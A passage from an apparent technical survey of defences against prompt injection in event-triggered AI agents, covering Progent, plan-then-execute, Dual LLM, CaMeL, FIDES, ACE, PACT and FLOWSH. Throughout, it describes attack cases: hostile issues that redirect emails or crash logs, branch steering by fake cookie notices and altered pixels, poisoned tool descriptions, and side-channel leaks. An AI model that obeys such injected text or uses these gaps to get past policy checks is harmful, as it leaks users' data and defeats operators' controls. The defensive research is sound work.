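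Jacob and colleagues tested this on 180 real bugs, using attacks that told the agent to create an unrelated file. The attack success rate fell from 98.9% to zero, but the share of bugs that the agent fixed correctly also fell, from 68.3% to 45.0%. They attribute the second drop to how much the written description matters in repairing real bugs.

The defence did not lower success rates on simpler tasks. A shopping agent received each customer review as two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supported the product and one for its relevance. It completed 22.4% of its tasks, compared with 21.8% without the defence. A calendar agent received the other person's suggested times as choices from fixed slots, and it completed 91% of its tasks, compared with 90% without the defence. Attacks succeeded 31.7% of the time against the unprotected shopping agent and 63.0% of the time against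 the unprotected calendar agent, but none succeeded against the protected versions.

These attacks tested whether hostile text could make the agent do something unrelated to its task. They didn't test deception, which Jacob and colleagues say their method doesn't prevent. For example, a false bug report could still direct the repair agent to the wrong part of the code. Numbers also need limits, because an integer of any size could encode a long message in its digits. A score from 0 to 10 is safer than an integer with no maximum. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists for a similar reason.

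### How Progent checks each tool call

Many agents need more freedom than a short list of actions allows. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a policy check between an agent and its tools. Each rule in the policy allows or forbids calls to a particular tool under stated conditions. A condition can, for example, compare a number with a limit, require a value from a list, or match text against a pattern. One rule might allow a Slack message only if the recipient is "alice".

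Ordinary code checks each call against the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and blocks it if any forbidding rule matches or no allowing rule does. By default, the agent receives a message explaining why its call was blocked, so it can continue with the rest of the task. A rule can instead end the run or refer the decision to the user.

A policy broad enough for every task would allow many attacks, so Progent has a language model write a separate policy for each task. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice emailed. The initial policy, based only on the request, lets the agent search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the model then proposes a broader policy that permits reading emails and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack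 name, the model proposes restricting posts to that name.

An SMT solver, a program that can prove whether a logical condition holds for all possible values, checks each proposed policy change. It tests whether the current policy already allows every call that the new policy would allow. If so, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise, it needs approval.

In the example, restricting Slack posts to one name passes the test. One of the recent emails then contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. Even if this misleads the model into proposing a rule that permits sending email, the solver identifies the change as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it. The set of permitted calls can't grow without approval, a guarantee Shi and colleagues call "monotonic confinement".

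### Letting a model write or widen the rules

Monotonic confinement doesn't ensure that the initial policy was right. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand. It also warns that policy updates may loosen restrictions when tool results contain hostile text. The solver can detect the loosening but not whether the task requires it, so the approver has to decide. In the example, the legitimate request for more tools and the malicious one both arrive in emails.

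Progent can accept every expansion, refuse every expansion, follow separate rules for each tool, or ask a person. In their main tests, Shi and colleagues had it accept every expansion to simulate a careless user. The low attack success rates in those tests therefore reflect how well the model wrote the policies, not the effect of refusing expansions.

Progent also assumes that the request used to write the initial policy is trustworthy. The labelling workflow breaks this assumption because its prompt contains the stranger's issue. If a model wrote the policy from the whole prompt, the stranger could influence which calls the policy allowed. The solver would then compare later changes with a policy that was already too broad. An operator can avoid this by giving the policy-writing model only the standing instruction.

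For a narrow task such as labelling, a person could write the rules, since the standing instruction is the same for every event. Progent supports such fixed policies and applies them before any model-written ones, so a model can't permit a call that they forbid. With no user present to approve new permissions, the operator could refuse them all. The agent would then fail on events that needed an action nobody had anticipated, but an outsider couldn't use prompt injection to expand its permissions.

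Even a well-written policy leaves some attacks possible. Shi and colleagues exclude from Progent's scope attacks on the text an agent returns and attacks that use only the calls a task requires, such as persuading a shopping agent to favour one suitable product over another. The labelling agent's policy has to permit both "bug" and "question", so it can't stop a stranger from getting the wrong label applied. Progent's rules also check the arguments of only one call at a time, so the operator would need a separate mechanism to limit how many issues an account can send to the agent.

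## Can the plan be settled before the event text is read?

A policy check like Progent's examines one tool call at a time. The model still chooses each call after reading the result of the previous one. In the plan-then-execute pattern, another of the six designs that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, the model chooses all the steps before it reads any outside text, and ordinary code prevents it from changing them. This pattern allows more than an action selector does because later steps can use the results of earlier ones.

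### From a standing instruction to a plan

The model first receives a trusted instruction and writes a list of tool calls. It fills in the values already available and leaves blanks for those that the run will produce. Code then makes the calls in the listed order. The result of one call can fill a blank in the next, but it can't add a call to the list.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, John Doe. The plan has two steps: read today's calendar, then send an email to John's address, with the body to be filled in later. An attacker who plants hostile text in a calendar entry can change what the email says, but can't make the assistant send a second email or redirect the first, because the plan fixed the steps and the address before the assistant opened the calendar.

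When an event triggers an agent, the standing instruction replaces the user's request. As with Progent's model-written policies, the planning model must receive nothing else, so the maintainers of the labelling workflow would have to withhold the issue's text until the model has written the plan.

### A planner that cannot read the values

Fixing the plan doesn't determine which model should read the outside text, or what happens to that model's output. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed the split that FIDES also uses, between a planner that has the tools and a quarantined model that reads the untrusted text. A controller, which is ordinary software, stores values, runs the tools and passes material to each model.

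Suppose a user requests a summary of their latest email. The planner instructs the controller to fetch the email and store it as VAR1. The controller does so without showing the planner the contents. The planner then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller inserts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model, stores the reply as VAR2 and notifies the planner that the summary is ready, again without revealing the text. Finally, the planner instructs the controller to display VAR2 to the user.

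If the email contains an injection, the quarantined model may well obey it, and Willison's design assumes that it will at some point. But the model can only write text, and that text goes into VAR2. Passing the text through further models doesn't make it safe, because an injection can survive a summary or a translation. Willison lets the planner see the quarantined model's answer only if the model had to choose from a fixed set of categories and the controller has checked that the answer is one of them.

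Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes software harder to write, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner undoes the protection. A hostile summary might also deceive the user into copying private data and pasting it into an attacker's website, which requires no tool call.

### The labelling workflow with two models

The maintainers could rebuild the labelling workflow this way. The planner writes three steps from the standing instruction. First, the controller stores the new issue's title and body as ISSUE. Second, it asks the quarantined model which of the five labels fits ISSUE and stores the answer as LABEL. Third, it attaches LABEL to the issue whose number GitHub put in the payload.

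| Component | What it receives | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The standing instruction, the five label names, and the names ISSUE and LABEL | Write the plan |
| Quarantined model | The planner's question and the issue's title and body | Return an answer |
| Controller | The plan and all the stored values | Check that the answer is one of the five labels and attach it |

If an attacker files an issue telling the agent to run a command, only the quarantined model reads the instruction, and the controller rejects any answer that isn't one of the five labels. The attacker can still get the wrong label applied.

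This is no safer than the action selector with a checked list of labels, because labelling involves only one decision. The variables become useful when an agent has to carry free text from one step to another. Suppose the maintainers also want the developer on duty to receive a summary of each crash report. The planner can write steps that look up the developer's address in the project's rota, have the quarantined model summarise ISSUE, and email the summary to that address. The stranger may control every word of the summary, but the planner never reads it, so it can't add steps to the plan or change the address, which comes from the rota. The remaining danger is to whoever reads the email, including any other agent that handles the developer's mail.

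### Keeping documents apart and deleting requests

Some events deliver text from several outsiders at once. Google's example workflow gave Gemini a batch of issues in a single prompt, so one hostile issue could affect how the model treated the rest. The map-reduce pattern addresses this threat by processing each document in a separate model call with no dangerous tools (the "map" step), then combining the answers (the "reduce" step).

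Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds this month's invoices in a set of files and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model call for each file determines only whether it is an invoice. An attacker could get a hostile file wrongly included, though they could also get a file included by sending a real invoice. The hostile file can't affect the decisions about other files. Similarly, an applicant's CV could boost its own ranking but couldn't discredit rival candidates. The final step has to preserve this separation, either by using ordinary code or by using a model after code has checked that each answer has a safe form, such as a number.

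Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use the term "context minimisation" for deleting a chatbot user's message before the model writes its answer. This deals with an injection in the request itself, such as text that a customer adds to a car quote request to get a large discount. In a medical example from the same paper, the system deletes the patient's message but keeps a model's summary of the symptoms, which may still contain hostile text. A stricter version deletes the summary too, but then the reply can't address anything specific the patient said.

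### Planning without seeing the installed tools

A planner usually reads descriptions of its tools, and outsiders may have written those too. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026) demonstrates this risk in IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that runs each app in isolation but trusts the apps' descriptions when planning. In the test, a user wanted fares from two taxi apps. One app's description contained an instruction to leave out the other app, and the user received only one fare.

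ACE stands for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, after its three phases. In the abstract phase, a model receives the user's request and, optionally, some trusted background, but no information about the installed apps. It invents the apps it would need, giving each a name, a description and a type for every input and output, then writes a short program that uses them. To summarise a file, for example, it might invent a document loader and a text summariser, and write a program that calls them in that order. The program can contain conditions and loops, but it is written in a restricted version of Python that other software can analyse.

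The concrete phase matches the invented apps to installed ones. Software discards installed apps whose descriptions differ too much from those of the invented apps, and a model judges each remaining pair separately. A hostile description can therefore promote its own app but can't get a competitor excluded, and no description can alter the program.

Before the program runs, ACE checks where its data could go. Each app is cleared for certain categories of data. ACE would reject a program that passes bank details to an email app cleared for personal but not financial data. The check also catches indirect leaks. A program that writes "0" or "1" depending on a secret reveals part of the secret without copying it, so ACE assigns the output the same category as the secret. If no combination of installed apps passes the check, ACE stops with an error message.

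In the execution phase, each app runs in its own container with only the permissions it needs, and code checks that its output has the declared type. When Li and colleagues made one of the taxi apps return an instruction instead of a fare, ACE reported a type error for that app and showed the other app's fare correctly.

On InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 injection cases, ACE never ran the attacker's app, whichever model did the planning. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, it ran an attacker's app three times in 2,000 trials. Each time, the app's description suited the user's task, and the injection played no part. The score counts only whether the attacker's app ran, not whether hostile text changed the values passed between legitimate apps. ACE's design prevents an injection in another app's output from making the attacker's app run, so a near-perfect result was to be expected.

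ACE ran the app the task called for in 84% of InjecAgent cases with GPT-4o, but in only about 60% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Qwen 2.5. On multi-step questions about a database, it reached the right result 81% of the time with GPT-4o and 86% with GPT-4.1. These models are now old, and a better planner would probably do better. Li and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness that a stronger model won't fix: they can't formally prove the information check sound, because Python's behaviour is too complex.

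### What a fixed plan guarantees

These designs all guarantee that untrusted text cannot add steps to the plan or change their order. Security researchers call this control-flow integrity. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the planner fixing which calls run, in what order and under what conditions. The guarantee holds as long as ordinary code carries out the plan and the planner has seen only trusted text, regardless of how well any model resists injection.

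The guarantee doesn't cover the values passed between the plan's steps. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that Google DeepMind's researchers found in Willison's two-model design. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planner correctly writes steps to open the notes, extract both details, fetch the document and send it. The quarantined model extracts the details, so anyone who can write in the notes can make it return a different address. Every step then runs as planned, but the document goes to the attacker. CaMeL, DeepMind's defence, labels values with their origin so that code can refuse an address that came from an untrusted source.

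A fixed recipient doesn't always help either. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a user who tells an assistant to answer an email with whatever information the sender wants. The plan is to read the email, search the user's mailbox and reply to the sender. If the sender is an attacker, a hidden injection can change what the assistant searches for, and the planned reply then carries private data to the attacker. An event-triggered agent that answers customers' emails would have the same weakness. For reasons like this, *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends combining plan-then-execute with other controls, such as minimal permissions and access only to the tools each task needs.

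### Steering between branches

Untrusted text can also influence which part of a plan runs. Suppose the maintainers want security reports to go to a private list and all other issues to get a public label. The planner writes both branches in advance, and the quarantined model's answer to a yes-or-no question selects one. A stranger able to influence that answer can choose the branch without adding anything to the plan. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering.

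Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL for agents that operate a computer through its screen by clicking and typing. Such agents seem poorly suited to advance planning because they normally look at a new screenshot before every action. In the adapted design, the planner writes one complete program, with fallbacks, before any model sees the screen. When the program runs, a quarantined vision model describes the screen, and another quarantined call compares the description with a condition the planner predicted, such as a cookie notice being visible. The program's code uses the result to choose a branch, clicks or types, and then repeats these steps.

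The resulting plans average about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. Roughly half of a plan consists of fallbacks that don't run on a given occasion. On 60 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work, adding systematic checks and fallbacks raised the number solved within three attempts from 11, for CaMeL with a generic prompt, to 35.

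Foerster and colleagues' main result is that the defence retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 of the automatically graded tasks without the defence. With it, the model solved 62 of those in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 on the first attempt. They also report a gain of up to 19% for small open models, which again depends on repeated attempts. With one such model, UI-TARS, the protected agent solved 77 of 339 tasks within three attempts, compared with 60 for the unprotected agent, but only 51 on the first attempt. An agent started by an event can't rely on several attempts, because some actions are irreversible and nobody is there to pick out the successful run.

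Planning everything at once used only 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES, which consults the planner again before every step but hides the untrusted values from it, solved a similar share of tasks but used 29.6 times as many.

Both branch-steering attacks in the study broke the assumption that the quarantined model accurately reports what is on the screen. The attacker controlled only an advertisement on a web page. In one attack, the model mistook the advertisement for a cookie notice, and the plan's routine for dismissing such notices sent the agent to the attacker's site. In the other, the attacker altered the advertisement's pixels to mislead the model about where to click.

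Foerster and colleagues tested two mitigations based on redundancy. One compares the screenshot with the web page's underlying code, and the other has a second, independent model confirm the answer. The first check stopped the false notice in simple advertisements but not in interactive ones. The second did not reliably distinguish false notices from real ones unless it also rejected many legitimate pages, and the pixel attack got past even its strictest setting. They conclude that any such check on screen-based agents will be probabilistic, because the same click might close a notice or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer.

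Most event-triggered agents are easier to protect in this respect. A tool that sends an email or attaches a label has a definite meaning, so a policy check can limit its arguments on every branch. The operator can also ask whether a stranger should be able to choose each branch, as with a list of allowed actions. Sending a harmless report to the security team wastes someone's time. A branch that closes an issue as spam is riskier, because an attacker might use it to hide a genuine report.

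### Routine events and unpredictable ones

Advance planning suits events that always call for the same steps. Each new issue needs a label and each incoming invoice needs filing, whatever the text says, so the payload only has to supply values. For an email and calendar assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that the choice and order of actions should depend on untrusted data, provided the plan language is flexible enough. For example, it needs loops to tell a user's regular collaborators about a holiday, because the list of people isn't known when the plan is written. Because the standing instruction doesn't change, the operator can have the plan written once, review it carefully and reuse it for every event.

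The pattern fits badly when the next step depends on an earlier result. An agent that answers questions from a database can still write one query and present the results, but if the planner never sees them, it can't check whether they answer the question or try another query if they don't. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to plot last week's sales from a billing service. The service has moved to a new address, so the planned call fails, and an agent that can't change its plan may repeat the call indefinitely. An agent that repairs failing software tests has a harder problem, because every repair can change which test fails next and why.

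A planner can write branches for the failures it foresees, but Xiang and colleagues argue that nobody can list every error in advance and that an attacker may influence which branch runs. They therefore want agents to revise their plans during the run. This lets untrusted text influence the planner again, and they call securing those revisions a central research challenge. They limit their argument to general-purpose agents and explicitly exclude agents with predefined workflows, which include most labelling and filing agents.

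Tests can easily miss this weakness. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan. They wrote 60 tasks that all require it, including 20 about managing GitHub repositories. In every task, the agent must also follow a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before checking out. CaMeL completed none of the 60 with any of the four models in the main comparison, although without a defence GPT-4o completed 53% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 60%. No attack on CaMeL succeeded either, but that means little when the agent completes no tasks. Tool Filter, which selects the permitted tools at the start of a task, completed at most 8%, because it often removed tools that turned out to be necessary later.

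These results come from tasks chosen to defeat advance planning, so they don't show how often real tasks would defeat it. The OSWorld experiments suggest that such tasks are less common than they seem, because many that appeared to need constant observation could be planned in advance once the planner wrote enough checks and fallbacks. CaMeL's score of zero on AgentDyn might therefore improve with a better planning prompt. But Foerster and colleagues accept that the approach cannot handle tasks in which the untrusted text itself specifies the steps.

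A GitHub issue can easily create such a task. In another of Xiang and colleagues' examples, a developer asks an agent to investigate a new issue and propose a fix, and the issue says to reproduce the bug by downloading and running some code. The investigation may require those steps, or they may be an attack, and human developers sometimes misjudge this too. A planner can't include the steps without reading the issue, and once it reads the issue, the guarantee no longer holds.

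## How does tracking the origin of data restrict what an agent does?

An agent can follow its plan exactly and still send a document to an attacker. In Willison's example, every step was correct, but Bob's address came from meeting notes that someone else could edit. Code can catch this by checking the address's origin label before a tool uses the address.

### Rules for integrity and secrecy

Origin labels can describe a value's integrity, which is how far to trust it, and its secrecy, which is who may see it. An issue on a public project has low integrity and no secrecy, because anyone could have written it and anyone can read it. A log from the project's own server may have high integrity and be secret.

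In the 1970s, Kenneth Biba wrote two rules for protecting integrity, which Narisetty and colleagues apply to agents. A program that reads data of lower integrity than its own drops to that data's level, and a program can't write to anything above its current level. An agent that reads a stranger's issue drops to the stranger's level, so it can't publish a package, which has a higher level because other people rely on it being trustworthy. Both rules are needed, because without the first the agent would keep its full authority after reading hostile text, and without the second the drop would have no effect.

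If *I*(*p*) is the integrity of program *p* and *I*(*d*) is the integrity of data *d*, the rules are:

- When *p* reads *d*, *I*(*p*) becomes the lower of *I*(*p*) and *I*(*d*).
- *p* may write to *d* only if *I*(*d*) ≤ *I*(*p*).

Dorothy Denning's 1976 lattice model covers secrecy as well. It orders labels by how restrictive they are, and information may move only to labels at least as restrictive as its own. Public data may flow into a secret file, and trusted data into an untrusted one, but not the reverse. Any two labels have a "join", the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. A value computed from several inputs gets the join of their labels.

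The simplest version has two levels for each property: trusted and untrusted, public and secret. Costa and colleagues also describe a richer version that uses sets of people. Let *W*(*x*) be everyone who could have written part of a value *x*, and *R*(*x*) everyone who may read it. If a program computes *z* from *x* and *y*, then

*W*(*z*) = *W*(*x*) ∪ *W*(*y*) and *R*(*z*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*).

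Suppose an agent writes a summary from a stranger's public issue and a crash log that only two maintainers, Ana and Ben, may read. The stranger then counts as a possible writer of the summary, and only Ana and Ben may read it. Summarising it again or translating it doesn't change this, because ordinary computation can only add writers and remove readers. Only a trusted party can lift the restriction, by deciding to treat the item as trusted, which is called endorsement.

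A policy can then allow a tool call with real consequences only if everyone in *W* is trusted, and a call that sends data out only if every recipient is in *R*. The condition on recipients limits what a hijacked agent can disclose, but Costa and colleagues note that it doesn't prevent prompt injection by itself, since hostile text could still determine which action the agent takes.

The policy check has to sit between the model and every tool. Narisetty and colleagues compare it to a reference monitor, an established computer security concept for code that examines every access, resists tampering and is small enough to verify. Even tools that look harmless need checking. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) points out that fetching a public web address is usually acceptable, but not if the address contains confidential data.

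### How CaMeL carries out a plan

CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", combines origin labels with a plan settled in advance. A capability here is a tag attached to a value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process. The planner reads the trusted request and writes its plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter, which takes the place of Willison's controller, runs the program, calling the tools, storing the results and passing untrusted text to the quarantined model, which returns any details in structured form.

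The interpreter tags each value with its sources and its permitted readers. It also records which values each new value depends on, so the new value inherits their tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy check, a Python function that receives the arguments with their tags. The function allows the call or refuses it with a reason.

To see this at work in an event-triggered agent, suppose a project collects crash logs on a private server. The standing instruction tells the agent to send the log for each new crash report to the developer responsible for that part of the code. A stranger files an issue that gives an outside email address as the developer's. The first three steps of the plan produce these values:

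| Step | Who could have written the result | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the new issue | The stranger | Anyone |
| Fetch the matching crash log | The project's server | The maintainers |
| Have the quarantined model extract the developer's address from the issue | The stranger | Anyone |

The fourth step is to email the log to the address. The quarantined model correctly extracted the address from the issue, and a filter that looks for hostile instructions might find none. But the interpreter passes both arguments and their tags to the email tool's policy check. The check blocks the call if the policy requires recipients to come from a trusted source, because the stranger supplied the address. It also blocks the call if recipients must be permitted readers of the log, because the address doesn't belong to a maintainer. Nikolaou and colleagues give a similar example, in which a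 plan extracts Bob's email address from a channel's messages and a rule forbids direct messages to untrusted recipients.

Requiring a trusted source also blocks honest reports that name a real maintainer. The planner can avoid this by looking up the address in the project's rota, as in the earlier crash summary example. The policy can still allow text from the issue in the body of the email.

CaMeL makes these checks only when the plan reaches each tool call, so an agent may do a lot of work before its plan fails. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles security alerts and needs approval to disconnect a computer from the network. If the plan has no approval step, CaMeL detects the problem only at the end, after a long analysis. Their extension of CaMeL, CaMeLoT, converts the plan into a diagram of its possible states and uses a model checker, a program that searches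 every path for a violation. If the checker finds one, it reports the path to the planner, which repairs the plan before any tool runs. The method approximates loops, so it can reject a safe plan. CaMeL still checks rules that depend on actual values, such as who may read a particular file, during the run. An operator who reuses one plan for every event could do the advance check once.

### How FIDES hides text from the planner

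Microsoft's FIDES lets the planner choose one tool call at a time. This makes it more flexible than CaMeL, but some results have to enter the planner's conversation along the way. FIDES therefore labels the whole conversation with the join of the labels of everything in it. As long as the conversation contains only trusted text, the planner's decisions count as trusted.

When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label of each part with the conversation's label. If adding a part would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES stores that part in a variable, as in Willison's two-model design, and shows the planner only the variable's name. For example, the planner might see when an email arrived, but only the variable's name in place of the subject and body. Unlike Willison's planner, it can also read the variable's contents, but then the conversation takes on the variable's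 label. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), keeping untrusted data out of the planner's context allows CaMeL and FIDES to apply more flexible rules.

Costa and colleagues define two basic policies. The trusted-action policy allows a consequential tool call only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted. The permitted-flow policy allows data to leave only if everyone who will receive it is permitted to read it. An operator can require either or both, depending on the tool, and can relax the trusted-action policy for particular arguments. For instance, when an agent sends a message, FIDES can require a trusted recipient but accept a body that depends on a web search.

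In the crash-log example, FIDES would keep the stranger's address in a variable labelled untrusted. The planner could try to email the log to the address in that variable, but the policy check would look up the variable's label and block the call. FIDES then reports the violation to the planner, which can try something else, such as using the rota.

### When one untrusted input taints everything after it

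Nobody can trace exactly which parts of a conversation influenced a language model's reply, so Costa and colleagues label each reply with the join of the labels on everything the model received. This is safe but often too strict. If an agent reads one email from a stranger and then does something unrelated, the unrelated action counts as untrusted too. This over-labelling can stop an agent from doing much of its work. When Costa and colleagues applied policy checks to an ordinary agent, without hidden variables, its completion rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks fell from 98.8% to 37.5%.

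Hiding text in variables reduces the problem, but a planner can still taint its own conversation by reading something it doesn't need. In one Slack task, the user had already named the channel, but the planner retrieved a list of all channels anyway. The list contained untrusted data, so the planner could no longer take actions that would otherwise have been allowed.

Event-triggered agents are especially prone to over-labelling because they receive the payload first. If a workflow pastes a stranger's issue into the prompt, the whole conversation is untrusted before the agent has done anything. By default, FIDES labels the initial messages trusted and public, which suits a user's own request. An operator who kept that default for a prompt containing the payload would label the stranger's words as trusted. The payload therefore needs to go into a variable from the start.

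Another approach is to work out which inputs affected the reply. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Shoaib Siddiqui and others that looks for a small part of the conversation that is enough to produce a similar reply. The model then answers again from that part alone. The new reply needs only that part's labels, so an irrelevant email no longer restricts it.

### A separate label for each argument

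*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) deals with over-labelling inside a single tool call. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. The page has to influence the body of the email, but it shouldn't affect who receives it. If a monitor records only that the call depends on an untrusted page, it can't distinguish this request from an attack in which the page supplies the recipient, so it has to allow both or block both. Fan and colleagues prove that any monitor with one trust level for the whole call will, in some settings, either allow an attack or block a legitimate call.

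PACT, a system that tracks the origin of data, gives each argument in a tool call a role. Recipients and web addresses are "targets", shell commands and database changes are "commands", passwords and access keys are "credentials", and the text of a message or report is "content". Other roles cover arguments that select an object or change how a tool behaves. PACT also records the sources and trust level of each value. A value built from several others inherits all their sources and the lowest of their trust levels. Before a call, code checks each argument against the requirements for its role, so text from a web page can fill a "content" argument but not a "target".

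FIDES can apply different rules to a message's recipient and its body, and CaMeL's policy functions receive the tags of each argument. An operator could therefore use either system to allow the summary and block the attack. Fan and colleagues count both among the systems that judge a call as a whole, which seems too harsh. PACT's practical advantage is that it comes with a standard set of roles, so the operator doesn't have to write a separate policy for every tool.

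PACT lets the agent change its plan after reading outside text, which makes it more flexible but gives up some protection. Hostile text might persuade the model to choose a dangerous tool and fill in its arguments with trusted values. CaMeL's fixed plan would prevent an attacker from adding that call. Fan and colleagues treat this attack as out of scope, along with harmful text in an argument that is allowed to contain outside content.

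*Agent-Sentry* (2026) also describes a graph that records the sources of each argument. Its edges connect each tool call to the earlier calls, or the user's prompt, that supplied its arguments. If the graph has no matching entry for a value's source, the system treats the value as hostile. The system can also count the consecutive untrusted retrievals that fed into a value, and it treats two or more as a sign that an injection has passed through several documents to obscure its origin.

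Some tasks require an agent to use an untrusted value even in a sensitive argument. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent can get the file's identifier only from a search result, which might also contain a request to send a copy to an attacker. A rule against all untrusted identifiers would block the legitimate task. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) proposes a system called SARA that lets outside text suggest an action but not authorise it.

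SARA examines each tool result for text that suggests an action, and tracks the suggested action and its arguments through later steps. When the agent proposes a call with outside effects, SARA checks whether the call serves the user's goal, follows from earlier authorised steps and has support for each argument. The report's identifier has support because the user asked for the report and an authorised search found it. The attacker's address has no support, and reappearing in later results doesn't give it any. These judgements depend on what the text means, so SARA can get them wrong. CaMeL's checks on tags avoid that uncertainty but block more legitimate uses of outside data.

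### Labels for shell commands

A coding agent often works through shell commands, which run other programs. A single command can read many files and contact several servers, and nobody can reliably predict which ones from the command's text. Labelling the result with everything the command could have read would attach far too many labels.

Kim and colleagues designed FLOWSH to observe what a command reads. It runs the command in a sandbox, a restricted environment where software can monitor file access and network traffic. FLOWSH adds the label of each file or web page the command reads to a label shared by the command and every program it starts. It holds any file changes in a separate layer until the command finishes, then applies them if the policy allows. It checks network requests before they leave, because data can't be recalled once a remote server has received it. It also saves labels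 with the files, so the record of a file's origin carries over when the agent starts a new session.

In one example, a user asks an agent to compare published research with a confidential design document. One of the papers contains text that leads the agent to install and run a malicious package. FLOWSH allows the downloads and searches, but asks for approval when the package would overwrite protected files and send out the design. Its labels are broader than PACT's because they apply to a whole command and don't distinguish between its arguments.

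Kim and colleagues wanted to reduce how often an agent asks for permission. They cite an Anthropic figure that users approve roughly 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, which suggests that many people stop reading them. In their tests, FLOWSH made 5.8 times fewer requests per completed office task than a permissive sandbox that asked about everything it couldn't guarantee was safe. On a benchmark of command-line work, it made 22.5 times fewer. Its completion rate was also lower, by 7.9 percentage points on the office tasks and 9.7 on the command-line work. An event-triggered agent usually has nobody to ask, so its operator would have to let FLOWSH refuse the actions it would otherwise ask about.

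### When information flows without being copied

Labels are easiest to track when a program copies or combines data. But a program can also reveal a secret by acting on it. For example, the program that ACE's check catches writes "0" or "1" depending on the secret. Security researchers call this an implicit flow.

Implicit flows also affect integrity, as in the branch steering that Foerster and colleagues studied. If a plan attaches the label "security" whenever the quarantined model classifies an issue as a security problem, a check on the argument passes because the word comes from the trusted plan. A system can account for the influence of the stranger who wrote the issue by adding the condition's provenance label to everything that happens inside the branch. The labelling call then counts as untrusted, and a strict policy would stop the agent from labelling issues at all.

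Garby and colleagues show that CaMeL correctly handles a plan that sends an email only when an account balance is above some threshold. The interpreter treats the email as secret, like the balance, and blocks it. The error they found arises when a plan skips a branch. Suppose a variable starts as "yes", with a public label, and a branch that depends on the secret would change it to "no". If the plan takes the branch, CaMeL updates the variable's label. If the plan skips the branch, the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value now reveals something about the secret. A later step can then act on the variable without violating the policy. J. S. Fenton described this problem in 1974.

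Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL treated untrusted text as trusted once a plan inserted it into longer fixed text. This is a plain programming error and should be easy to fix. The skipped-branch problem is harder to fix, because an interpreter that tracks only the code that runs can't label an assignment that was skipped.

FIDES deliberately does not prevent most implicit flows. Costa and colleagues prove a weaker property called explicit secrecy, which means that whenever the agent carries out the same sequence of steps from two starting states that differ only in their secrets, the public results are the same. An attacker may still learn something from which steps the agent chose. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would mean banning nearly every publicly visible action once the agent had read a secret. Web browsers and other systems make the same compromise.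 An agent that labels public issues and holds no secrets has no secrets to leak this way, but the stranger can still influence its choices.

### Side channels in CaMeL

A side channel reveals information through some by-product of a program's work, such as how long it takes. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, discuss three that could affect CaMeL:

- **Loop counts.** If a plan repeats a harmless web request as many times as a secret number, anyone who can see the server's log can count the requests.
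- **Errors.** If a plan fails only when a secret meets some condition, the failure reveals whether it did.
- **Timing.** If one branch takes longer than another, the delay can show which one ran.

Tallam and Miller present side channels as something CaMeL overlooks, but Narisetty and colleagues credit CaMeL's designers with demonstrating some of these leaks. Tallam and Miller suggest limiting or combining repeated requests, returning errors as ordinary results, and making sensitive operations always take the same amount of time. They also recommend a strict mode that blocks consequential calls, or asks the user to confirm them, in any loop whose length depends on a secret. These measures are sensible, but Tallam and Miller don't report testing them against side-channel attacks.

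An outsider needs to observe the by-product to use it. On a public GitHub project this may be easy, since anyone can see when an agent posts comments and how many it posts. An agent that files internal reports gives an outsider much less to observe.

### What noninterference would guarantee

The strongest standard for a system like this is noninterference, which requires that changing something an observer isn't allowed to see has no effect on anything the observer can see. For integrity, it requires that changing a stranger's text has no effect on any result labelled trusted.

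This guarantee is hard to state for language models because they may answer the same question differently each time. Garby and colleagues therefore compare the probabilities of all the visible outcomes. They allow hidden data to affect only whether a run finishes, and they count a run stopped by a policy check as unfinished. Let *μ* and *ν* be the outcome probabilities for two runs that differ only in hidden data. Each may total less than 1, with the remainder being the probability that the run doesn't finish. The guarantee is that a single set of probabilities *ω*, with a total of at most 1, is at least as large as both *μ* and *ν* for every outcome.

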